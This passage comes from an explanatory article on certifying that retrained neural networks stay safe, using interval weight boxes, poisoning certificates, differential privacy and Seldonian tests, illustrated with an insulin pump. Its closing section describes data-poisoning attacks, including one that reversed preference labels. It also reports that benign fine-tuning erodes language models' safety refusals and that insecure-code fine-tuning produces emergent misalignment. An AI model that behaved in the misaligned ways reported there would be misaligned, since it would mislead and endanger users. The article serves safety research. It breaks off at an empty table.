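Suppose an image shows a 3 and, across all networks in the box, its score for "3" lies between 2.0 and 3.1 and its score for "8" lies between 0.4 and 1.7. Every network in the box scores "3" above "8". If the range for "8" reached 2.2, the method would count the image as an error because the ranges would overlap, even if no single setting of the weights lowers one score and raises the other that far. The share of images that pass is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy of every network in the box on the images tested.

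For speed, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe each interval by its centre and radius. Multiplying $1 \pm 0.2$ by $2 \pm 0.4$ gives a centre of 2 and a radius of

$$1 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.88,$$

so the result runs from 1.12 to 2.88. The exact lower limit is $0.8 \times 1.6 = 1.28$. The shortcut is slightly pessimistic, but it needs only four ordinary matrix multiplications per layer, and a full check costs at most about four times as much as running the network.

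One of the two separate problems with depth is that the real effect of changing the weights accumulates from layer to layer. If the example had ten layers with one weight each, all starting at 1, keeping the output above 1.5 would require limiting each weight's fall to about 2.8%, compared with 25% for a single layer.

The calculated limits also become looser than the real effect. Suppose a layer's output $u$ lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and later layers compute $u - u/2$. The true result lies between 0.8 and 1.2, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives 0.4 to 1.6, a range three times as wide. *BARRIER* (2026), which uses intervals to make networks forget selected information, calls this the wrapping effect.

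Uncertainty in an early weight passes through every later layer, so it widens the final limits the most. A search for a large box therefore tends to give early layers very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network, those layers may be effectively frozen, leaving only the last few able to learn.

### A larger region can be less useful

The search enlarges the box by adjusting its bounds with gradient steps, and applies a penalty whenever the certified score violates its limit. The penalty grows while the score violates the limit and shrinks once it complies. Accuracy changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so the search uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The final box can slightly violate the limit, so a last calculation certifies it using true accuracy.

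In one test on handwritten digits, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that best allowed the network to learn a second task had appeared much earlier. The later steps seemed to enlarge the box by widening the ranges of weights with little influence on the output, while leaving the weights needed for the next task almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes as the process runs, certify each one, and choose among them when new data arrive.

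In the pump example, a larger safe box is not necessarily a better one. The ceiling requires $400w + b \le 5$. One safe box allows $w$ from 0 to 0.015 and $b$ from −2 to −1. Another allows $w$ from 0 to 0.016 and $b$ from −1.6 to −1.4, so it has about a fifth of the area. If fitting next month's readings requires $w = 0.016$ and $b = -1.5$, only the smaller box contains that network.

A manufacturer that can guess what the network will learn next can shape the box of permitted weights to suit that task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this with a small sample of data from the second task. They used it to estimate which weights that task would need, froze the others, and let the search use all its tolerance on the unfrozen weights. In 15 runs on handwritten digits, average accuracy on the second task rose from 0.20 to 0.73 when they froze 82.5% of the weights, though results varied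 a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18. Accuracy was about 0.36 with 50% of the weights frozen and below 0.1 with 95% frozen. The best choice made without data from the second task reached 0.39.

The future data affect only how useful the box is. If the guess about them is wrong, the network may learn the new task badly, but its accuracy on the old task still can't fall below the certified level.

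### From a test sample to the old task

The definition concerns average behaviour over $P$, but a manufacturer has only a finite number of old examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. For a score between 0 and 1, $N$ independent examples and a permitted failure probability $\beta$, the certified score on the sample must be at most

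$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

A manufacturer that wants to promise 90% accuracy with 95% confidence has to certify about 93.9% accuracy on 1,000 examples, or 91.2% on 10,000.

The 5% risk arises once, when the manufacturer draws the old examples. If that sample was representative, no later dataset can break the guarantee, even an adversarial one. This is much stronger than a promise that each update will probably be safe.

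The calculation requires a box that doesn't depend on the test examples. The published pseudocode uses the same dataset to train the network and to search for the box, so a manufacturer who followed it would need a fresh sample for the certificate. If the manufacturer saves ten boxes and the 95% confidence has to cover all of them at once, the requirement with 1,000 examples rises from 93.9% to about 95.1%.

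### Results on images and text

Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which a network learns one after another. Ordinary training tends to make the network forget the earlier pairs, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and one final layer, and averaged the results of 100 runs. When the network was given the pair that an image came from, accuracy on the earlier digits stayed high with every method they tested. When it had to tell all the digits apart, accuracy fell with every method as more pairs were added. Training inside the box was about as accurate as the usual methods for reducing forgetting, and only it provided a useful limit on how much the network could forget.

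Keeping some old data helped considerably. If the network learned a new pair too poorly, the program drew 200 stored examples of each earlier task and computed a new box around the current weights. With 15,000 stored examples, this outperformed an established method that also replays old data. But each new box is a new certificate, so this version gives up part of the original aim. Using only 200 examples would also require a statistical margin of almost nine percentage points.

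For Split-CIFAR, which does the same with small photographs, the researchers trained a standard 18-layer network on the first pair of classes and then updated only its last layer. When the task was always to tell animals from vehicles, the method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved without a guarantee.

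They used language models in a similar way. Five existing models turned comments into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and they trained a single linear layer to recognise hate speech from these. They certified a box for that layer on one collection of comments, then updated the layer on five others. In a second test, they adapted a classifier of positive, negative and neutral text from English to other languages. In both tests the boxes guaranteed a non-trivial minimum accuracy on the original task, sometimes with slightly worse performance on the new one.

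Updating only one linear layer avoids most of the problems with intervals. Each class's score has its own weights, so the limits for any single example can be exact. The calculation is still somewhat pessimistic because it assumes the worst weights for each example separately, while a real network uses one set for all of them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could supply a certified region to people who fine-tune its model, since fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards. But these experiments never changed the language models themselves, and so don't show that a useful region exists for a whole language model.

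### An earlier design with nested boxes

The idea of a certified box of weights goes back at least to InterContiNet, which Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, designed to prevent forgetting. Each task gets a box inside the previous task's box. The formula for the new centre can't produce a point outside the old interval, so no projection is necessary:

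$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \tanh(\mu)\, r_{\text{old}}.$$

Training adjusts the centre $\mu$ of each weight's interval freely but limits the radius so that the new interval stays inside the old one. If the old interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2, so that its radius $r_{\text{old}}$ is 0.2, and the new centre is 1.1, the new radius can be at most 0.1. Training then fixes the centres and shrinks the radii until the worst network in the box formed by these intervals classifies a chosen share of the examples correctly.

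On one sequence of clothing images, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. With the threshold set at 95% of that figure, its accuracy on the task was guaranteed to stay at or above about 90.5%. But the guarantee can be a very poor estimate of actual accuracy. With the threshold at 5% of that figure, the guaranteed accuracy was below 5%, while actual accuracy stayed above 90% throughout.

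For photographs, Wołczyk and colleagues set the threshold at only 10%. In most of those tests, the network chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time and the guarantee was worthless.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for searching for any valid box instead of a large one, which makes it prone to collapse. They also take the range of step sizes for its radii, from 1,000 down to $10^{-20}$, as a sign of numerical instability. InterContiNet computes its guarantees on training data without correcting for sampling. In a timing test with two Split-MNIST tasks, InterContiNet took 70 seconds, the newer method took 43, and ordinary training took 16.

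InterContiNet also excludes batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using running averages, because later data would change those averages unpredictably. Wołczyk and colleagues note that, because the boxes only shrink, a malicious dataset could leave the weights no room to change. The pump's ceiling doesn't have this problem because the rule is the same every month, so one box can serve indefinitely.

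### Keeping an old safety rule in reinforcement learning

*SafeAdapt* replaces average accuracy with the stricter requirement that a network never pick a forbidden action. The designers supply a table $U(s, a)$, which is 1 (forbidden) if action $a$ in state $s$ has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step, and 0 otherwise. They don't need to know the probability of each next state. The method then lists every state with at least one forbidden action and searches for a box of weights within which the network's preferred action is safe in every listed state.

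The search again needs a smoother measure than a yes-or-no safety check, so it uses the total probability the network gives to safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $M/(M+1)$, the most probable action must be safe. With two safe actions, for example, a total above 2/3 means that at least one has a probability above 1/3, while the forbidden actions together have less than 1/3.

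Because the program checks every relevant state, the guarantee has no sampling error and doesn't depend on which states the system visits. It requires a finite list of states and actions, at least one safe action in each state, an original network that already passes the check, and a system that always takes the action its network ranks highest. A system that sometimes picks at random could still choose an unsafe one.

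The experiments used two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. In the second task, the holes or poisoned apples are in different places. The table compares three ways of learning the second task, with results averaged over ten runs. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for the first task.

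| World | Method | Old task: states with a safe choice | Old task: safe episodes | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Certified box | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unrestricted training | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | Elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
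| Poisoned Apple | Certified box | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

The penalty helped on Frozen Lake, but a strong enough reward can always outweigh a penalty. In Poisoned Apple, all three methods produced safe episodes and differed only in states that the agent didn't happen to visit, so observing the agent would not have revealed the difference.

The box restricted learning more on a larger lake. On an 8-by-8 grid, the agent trained within the box reached the new goal in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other two methods. All grid sizes used the same small network, so a larger network might do better.

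The table of forbidden actions covers only the next step. That is enough in these grids, where an agent can always step somewhere safe. For a car, the table would also have to forbid every action that takes the car out of the recoverable set. The researchers suggest deriving such a table from a shield.

### Projecting the weights of a robot's controller

*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) had already used projection for continuous states and for safety over many steps. Its method starts from a model of the robot instead of a trained network, and relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, so that within each piece the control is $Kx + b$ for some fixed $K$ and $b$.

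1. A program divides the robot's possible states into cells, and the possible values of $K$ and $b$ into groups.
2. For each cell and group, it calculates every cell that the robot might reach in one step.
3. It works backwards from the obstacles and deletes any cell from which every group might lead to an obstacle or a deleted cell.
4. Each remaining cell keeps a list of safe groups. Designers assign it one of them and train a small network for that cell.
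5. A projection changes that network's last layer so that all its linear pieces within the cell belong to the chosen group.

The robot then never leaves the remaining cells, whatever data the small networks were trained on. The cells need to be analyzed only once, but the projection has to find the current linear pieces again after each update of the earlier layers.

This works for avoiding obstacles but not for reaching a goal, because a network can stay within its safe group while the robot drives in circles. Sun and Shoukry use the model to choose groups that are likely to move the robot toward the goal, but whether it arrives depends on the training and the data. They therefore have to check after training that the robot reaches the goal and retrain the cells that fail, which leaves the other cells unchanged.

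In simulation, small networks with four hidden neurons per cell avoided every obstacle. Ordinary networks trained on the same demonstrations crashed from some starting points, even with three layers of 128 neurons. A physical model car also completed several laps of a track safely. The main drawback is the number of cells, which rose from 69 to 17,664 when a simple test system went from two state variables to ten. The time to build the graph grew from under a second to almost three hours.

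Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, avoid the cells by testing updates in simulation. They start from a safe backup controller and add a network whose output is initially zero. At each update, they estimate how quickly safety could change with the weights, and project the update onto the region they estimate to be safe. The method resisted a demonstrator who deliberately gave bad advice. But the estimates come from samples, and the simulations cover only a chosen set of scenarios, so an unsafe update could pass. Each update also needs new tests, which a certified box makes unnecessary.

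### What the old certificate leaves out

A box that preserves the old task doesn't make the new one safe. In Frozen Lake, the certificate guarantees that the agent avoids the old holes on the old lake, but any avoidance of the new holes comes from ordinary training. The designers would need to know where the new holes will be to include them in the certificate in advance.

A guarantee of average accuracy also allows a lot of harm. A network that must be right on 90% of old examples may be wrong on every example from a group that makes up a tenth of them. The guarantee applies only to $P$, the distribution from which the old examples came. If a clinic certified a pump's network on adults' records and later gave the pump to children, the box would still preserve accuracy on adults but would not guarantee it on children. The same problem arises if a wearer's own readings gradually change.

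A box can give stronger protection when the rule must hold for every input instead of on average. Interval arithmetic can check such a rule because inputs can be intervals too. For the pump with $w$ between 0 and 0.015, $b$ between −2 and −1, and readings $g$ between 40 and 400, the product $wg$ lies between 0 and 6. Adding $b$ gives a range from −2 to 5, and the ReLU raises the lower end to 0. The rate therefore stays between 0 and 5 units an hour for every reading and every network in the box, however often each reading occurs. A regulator might want this sort of evidence in a plan for future changes to a medical device. However, the limits loosen faster when both inputs and weights are ranges, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' experiments certify only accuracy on samples.

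## Guarantees about the training procedure

Training needs a projection to stay inside a certified region of weights. Some training procedures stay within safe limits without one, even if the architecture can represent unsafe functions.

For the one-neuron pump with $b$ fixed at −1.5, every $w$ from 0 to 0.01625 is safe, but $w = 0.018$ is not. Suppose each month's training starts from $w = 0.015$ and takes 100 steps. At each step, the program clips every example's gradient to between −1 and 1, averages the results and multiplies the average by 0.00001. Each step then moves $w$ by at most 0.00001, so 100 steps move it by at most 0.001. Whatever the log contains, the final weight is between 0.014 and 0.016, which is within the safe range.

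The proof depends on the details of the procedure. If the second month's training continued from the first month's weight instead of starting again at 0.015, $w$ could reach 0.017. The short steps also limit what the pump can learn, so a wearer who needs $w = 0.010$ will never get it.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute a region of this kind for larger networks. It contains the weights that a procedure would produce from any training set of a given size. With more layers or longer training, the computed region can become too large to prove anything useful. Most researchers therefore make a smaller promise, which covers only datasets close to a given dataset $D$:

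$$\forall D' \text{ with } d(D, D') \le n:\quad f_{A(D')} \models \Phi.$$

Here $d$ is the number of examples in which the two datasets differ. The guarantee is meant to protect against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training data to make the trained model misbehave.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit an attacker's influence by training many networks on separate parts of the data.

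1. A fixed formula assigns each example to one of $k$ groups. It uses only the example's own content, so adding one example never moves another.
2. The program trains one network on each group. It sorts the examples and fixes the random seed, so the same group always produces the same network.
3. For each new input, the networks vote.

Inserting or removing one example changes one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 networks classify a glucose trend and vote 35 to 15 for sounding the alarm. Each change to the training data can move one vote from "alarm" to "silence", which reduces the 20-vote lead by two. After nine changes the vote could be 26 to 24, and after ten it could be tied.

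Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tie to the class with the lower number. If "alarm" has the lower number, the prediction survives ten changes. If "silence" does, it survives nine. In general, for $n_1$ votes against $n_2$, the number is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may go into a different group. The result of the 35-to-15 vote therefore holds for up to five altered examples, or four if "silence" wins ties. If an attacker can only change labels, and the program assigns groups without looking at the labels, each wrong label affects only one group. The result then holds for up to ten wrong labels, or nine if "silence" wins ties.

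*Run-Off Election* (2023) improves the method slightly by holding a second vote between the two leading classes. The table gives its results. Certified accuracy here means the share of test images that the networks classify correctly and would still do so after any attack of the given size.

| Training set | Networks | Examples inserted or removed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 digits) | 1,200 | 100 | 92.4% |
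| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 79.4% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 500 | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | 50 | 5 | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 60 | 12.4% |

Twenty examples are 0.04% of CIFAR-10's training set. Using more networks allows larger certificates, up to $k/2$ changes, but each network learns from less data. In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy without any attack fell from 70.2% with 50 networks to 44.5% with 1,000. The problem can be worse when labels are scarce. On one collection of linked documents, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports an accuracy of just over 20% with 100 groups, though also training on the unlabelled data raised it to between 70% and 80%.

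The vote count assumes that a single change can flip any network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the number of wrong labels each network can withstand. Suppose ten networks vote 8 to 2, ties go to the original winner, and changing any network's vote requires 20 wrong labels. An attacker has to change four votes, which takes 80 wrong labels, so the prediction survives 79 wrong labels instead of 3.

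On CIFAR-10, a group of ten networks certified this way withstood a median of 219 wrong labels, compared with 173 for a group of 1,000. A single network trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the groups did, so partitioning may not help at all. But the calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and is an approximation for real ones.

Practical attacks may also fall well short of the worst case. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that altered 10% of the human preference data used to train a small language model. For one target topic, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% against a vote among 20 models. A vote among 20 can't certify protection against more than ten changes, so the protection observed here went far beyond what could be proved, though a better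 attack might succeed more often.

### Bounding every reachable weight

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) train a single network in the ordinary way. Alongside training, their program calculates a range for each weight that includes every value training could produce from any allowed version of the dataset.

1. The box starts as a single point, because the program knows the starting weights.
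2. At each step, interval arithmetic gives the lowest and highest gradient that each example could have for any weights in the box.
3. For each weight, the program finds the $n$ examples whose alteration could change the average gradient the most, and widens the range of gradients accordingly.
4. It moves the box's lower and upper limits by the most extreme steps in that range.

After training, a prediction is certified if every network in the box makes it. If an attacker can replace examples with anything, training must also clip the gradients, since a single example could otherwise move the weights without limit. The proof covers one choice of starting weights and one order of the data.

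The calculation can be very pessimistic. Suppose a pump's model has a single weight $w$, which learns the average of 100 logged doses, each between 0 and 5 units. Each example's gradient is $w - y$, where $y$ is the logged dose, and each step subtracts a tenth of the average gradient from $w$. An attacker who alters one dose can shift the average, and therefore $w$, by at most 0.05 units.

The box gives a different answer. Let $e$ be the distance from the correct $w$ to either edge of the box. In reality, a weight that is too high has a higher gradient, which pulls it back, so any error shrinks by a tenth at each step. The program pairs the lowest weight with the highest gradient, as if they could occur together, so the error grows by a tenth instead:

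| | Change at each step | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True worst case | $e \to 0.9e + 0.005$ | 0.05 |
| Interval arithmetic | $e \to 1.1e + 0.005$ | 5.8 |

After 50 steps, the box extends further in each direction than the whole range of possible doses. It is still correct but too wide to prove anything, so the method works best with large batches of data and short training.

The method did well in a test on retinal scans, where Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the end of an existing network to recognise a further disease. Each batch had 3,000 scans of that disease, and the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 of their labels could be wrong. On handwritten digits, the method never certified more than partition-and-vote did, but it took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours to train partition-and-vote's 3,000 networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues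 report that for tasks with several classes, the bounds often become useless within a few training steps.

Later methods produce tighter boxes but need much more computation. *MIBP-Cert* (2024) calculates each training step exactly and approximates only between steps. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole training run into one optimisation problem. For a classifier with ten weights, 128 examples and one possibly wrong label, this reduced the combined width of the box from 339.7 to 15.3, but increased the calculation time from two seconds to 54 minutes.

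Even the tightest box includes combinations of weights that no dataset produces. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by also including the final test in the optimisation problem, which gives the exact worst case. So far it covers only linear models. On a task with 100 examples, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour for at most five wrong labels. The older interval methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% on the same small tasks.

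### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure that holds for every dataset, with no need to start from a trusted one. A randomised procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

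When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, one person's record hardly affects the result, so someone who studies the trained network can learn little about whether that record was in the data. Training usually achieves this by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise at every step.

The same inequality limits poisoning if $S$ is the set of unsafe networks. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0$, and training on the correct log produces an unsafe network with probability 0.001. If an attacker alters one record, the probability is at most $e^{0.1} \times 0.001 \approx 0.0011$. For $k$ altered records, we can change them one at a time and apply the definition at each step:

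$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta\big(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big).$$

The limit is 0.0027 for 10 altered records and 0.15 for 50. From 70 records on it is above 1, so it excludes nothing.

Differential privacy also doesn't make any particular network safe. It guarantees only that similar datasets give similar results. In the example, we needed a separate reason to believe that the correct log rarely produces an unsafe network. A procedure that ignores its data and always sets the pump to 6 units an hour is perfectly private, even if that rate is unsafe.

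### Tampered data and new data

Poisoning certificates and differential privacy both give weaker guarantees as the training data differ more from the original set. This is acceptable for an attacker who can alter a few records, but monthly retraining changes far more. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces about 8,600 readings a month, and next month's log contains none of this month's readings. Even if the manufacturer retrains on the last twelve months of data, each new month replaces a twelfth of it, so a certificate for ten changes does not cover the resulting network.

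The manufacturer can compute a new certificate for each month's log, which protects that month's training against a few false readings. However, this still requires a check every month, and it assumes that the rest of the log is correct.

Better proofs may not extend these certificates far. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $m$ examples to get a particular prediction right, then a training set of $N$ examples can withstand only $N/m$ poisoned ones, to within a constant factor. If the pump needs 100 readings to learn how the wearer responds at dinner time, a month's log could withstand on the order of 86 false ones. According to the paper, if the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote already comes within a constant factor of this limit when it uses the most data-efficient learner. If an attacker swaps every label, the relabelling argument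 rules out any guarantee of correct answers.

The guarantee can fade more slowly for procedures that take little information from each record. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) adjusts a language model using only users' preferences, and bounds the probability that $m$ false preferences in each round change the final model. The bound is proportional to $2m + 1$, so it is seven times as high for ten false preferences as for one. It also falls with the square root of the number of users.

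### Uniform convergence

Statistical guarantees allow the whole dataset to change, provided that the new data come from the same source as the cases the network will meet in use. The most general kind, uniform convergence, covers every function in a class at once. Suppose the class has $M$ functions and the training set consists of $n$ independent draws from any distribution. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function in the class satisfies

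$$|\text{training error} - \text{true error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where error is the share of wrong answers. Since the bound covers the whole class, it doesn't matter which function the training algorithm picks, or how.

A network with two 8-bit weights can compute at most 65,536 functions. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, its training error is within 2.7 percentage points of its true error. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has 11.7 million weights. If each has 32 bits, the same formula with CIFAR-10's 50,000 examples bounds the gap at 5,100 percentage points, even though the gap can never exceed 100. More refined measures of a class's size, such as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, also cover infinite classes, but Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe the resulting bounds as typically useless for large modern networks.

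Tighter bounds take the training procedure and the data into account. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use reachable weights to measure how much a network's error could change if a few training examples were different. If it could change very little, the network can't have relied heavily on memorising particular examples, so its training error is a good guide to its true error. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones that were also fully proved, but they cover the gap between training error and true error averaged over possible training sets, not the gap for a particular trained network.

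In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) bound the error of one trained network. They train five more networks, each without a fifth of the data, and use the omitted examples to test a simple classifier built on each network's internal features. Their bound is the sum of this classifier's error, the rate at which it disagrees with its network, and the rate at which that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data. Each term includes a margin for sampling error.

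| Dataset | Network | Error on test images | Proven limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small vision transformer | 37.1% | 99.3% |

This is a large improvement, since one of the best limits for CIFAR-10 in 2022 was about 58%. But 12.4% is still almost three times the error measured on test images, and the limit for the transformer is nearly worthless. The calculation also has to be repeated for every retrained network, so in that respect it is more like an ordinary test than a certificate for a class of networks.

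### Seldonian algorithms

A training procedure can also be designed to return a network only if it passes a safety test. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) calls such procedures Seldonian. The user chooses a limit on some undesirable behaviour and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm uses part of the data to train a candidate and the rest to test it. It returns the candidate only if the test shows, with confidence $1 - \delta$, that the behaviour stays within the limit. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". One of the paper's examples adjusts insulin doses for simulated people with diabetes.

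Suppose the pump's alarm may miss at most 5% of oncoming lows, and the manufacturer has set aside records of 1,000 lows for the test. At 95% confidence, the margin for sampling error is again 3.9 percentage points, so the candidate passes only if it misses 11 or fewer. With 100 recorded lows, the margin is 12.2 points, so even a candidate that misses none would fail. The algorithm then returns nothing, and the pump keeps its old alarm.

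This guarantee depends on neither the architecture nor the quality of the training. A candidate trained on poisoned data will probably fail a test on correctly labeled records. But if a clerical error has swapped the labels in the test records too, an alarm that learned the wrong rule will pass.

The 5% risk applies to each update. Over a year of monthly updates, the chance of releasing at least one bad alarm could be as high as 46%, even if the months are independent. Keeping the risk for the whole year at 5% raises the margin to 5.2 points, so 1,000 recorded lows are no longer enough. Each test also needs fresh records, because if the algorithm keeps adjusting a failed candidate and retesting it on the same lows, the candidate may eventually pass by luck.

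### When the model changes its own data

These statistical guarantees assume that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution the network will be used on. Readings in a pump's log are not independent, because those taken five minutes apart are nearly the same. A thousand such readings cover less than four days and contain much less information than a thousand independent ones. The manufacturer can reduce this problem by taking one low from each of 1,000 wearers, but the guarantee then applies to wearers on average and may fail for any individual wearer.

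Adaptation invalidates the second part. Suppose the alarm passes its test on lows recorded while the pump used its old dosing network. An update then makes the pump deliver more insulin after dinner, and more of the lows happen at night, when glucose falls more slowly. The alarm hasn't changed, but its 5% limit was proved for a different mixture of lows and no longer applies.

Göring and colleagues also computed limits for ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs, and present this as an extension of their method to shifted data. They needed labelled photographs from the new set to do this. The pump's manufacturer would likewise have to record lows under the new dosing network before testing the alarm again. If each wearer had one low a week, a trial with 250 people would take about a month to record 1,000 lows. A pump that learned from every reading would have changed its dosing thousands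 of times by then.

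## Why general-purpose language models resist this kind of certificate

Suppose the pump's manufacturer adds an assistant built on a language model. When a wearer types "I'm going for a run in ten minutes", the assistant replies and switches the pump to its exercise setting. The manufacturer wants a guarantee that the assistant never gives dangerous advice, even after further training on new conversations.

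A language model writes one token at a time. The network scores every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A separate program picks a token, usually one with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, so the question is whether any rule about a transformer's replies can hold for all possible weights.

### A few words are enough to break a rule

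Suppose the specification forbids the reply "Take ten more units now". Some weights make a transformer produce it whatever the wearer types. The transformer can do this using only the latest token, by writing "Take" at the start of a reply, "ten" after "Take", and so on. The architecture therefore can't guarantee that the assistant never gives this reply, and the same argument works for almost any other sentence.

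Transformers can also do far more than recite sentences, although the best-known results depend on assumptions about length and precision. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for anything a computer can calculate, some member of the class calculates it for inputs of any length. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, point out that many proofs of this property for transformers implicitly use a larger or more precise model for longer inputs. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the number of weights and their precision fixed, but needs a context window (the text the model can read at once) that grows with the task. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a single transformer with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, partly because the numbers marking each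 token's position eventually repeat.

Deployed models have a fixed context window, and another program decides what goes into it. Cui and colleagues showed that the system's memory depends on that program. If it replaces old text with short summaries, the system has constant memory. If it drops one token from the front for each one it adds at the end, memory is limited by the length of the input. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, let the text grow instead. With a suitable prompt and no change to its weights, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could follow the 2,027 rules of a system that can simulate any computer. If the surrounding program can run Python code, the system is Turing-complete regardless of what the transformer does.

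These results matter most for a certificate that covers one trained model and all prompts. A prompt can be a program, so if the text can grow without limit, no general method can decide whether the model will ever write a given sentence. A limit on length makes the question decidable but still impractical to answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

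Qiao and colleagues also proved something that looks like a slope limit. In a transformer with $L$ layers, changing one token of an $n$-token prompt, other than the last, changes the final scores by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}.$$

For very long prompts this becomes tiny. But $C$ depends on the weights, so training can raise it. Capping the weights prevents this but hurts performance, as Newhouse and colleagues found with their Lipschitz transformers.

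The relabelling argument applies to language models too. In a common form of safety training, people compare two replies and mark the better one. If someone reverses every mark, the same algorithm trains the model towards the replies that people rejected. Pretraining on text already makes the model more likely to give one kind of reply than the other, but that bias also comes from data.

### Safety training that later training undoes

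Bad weights matter more because ordinary training can lead to them. Companies usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless, standard instruction data can weaken these refusals, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several later studies with the same finding. It also lists proposed causes, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, or only a small share of the weights. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports in its title that a simple test on the network's internal values can still pick out harmful requests after the model has become worse at refusing them.

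In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws and found that the models then also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley's group presented almost the same code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. Checking the training data for bad code would therefore miss part of the cause, since the apparent intention behind the code also matters.

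The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on risky financial data. They then tried to repair the model by steering, which shifts its internal activations in a chosen direction while it runs. They used a direction associated with honesty, taken from the original model.

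| Model | Misaligned replies | Average alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
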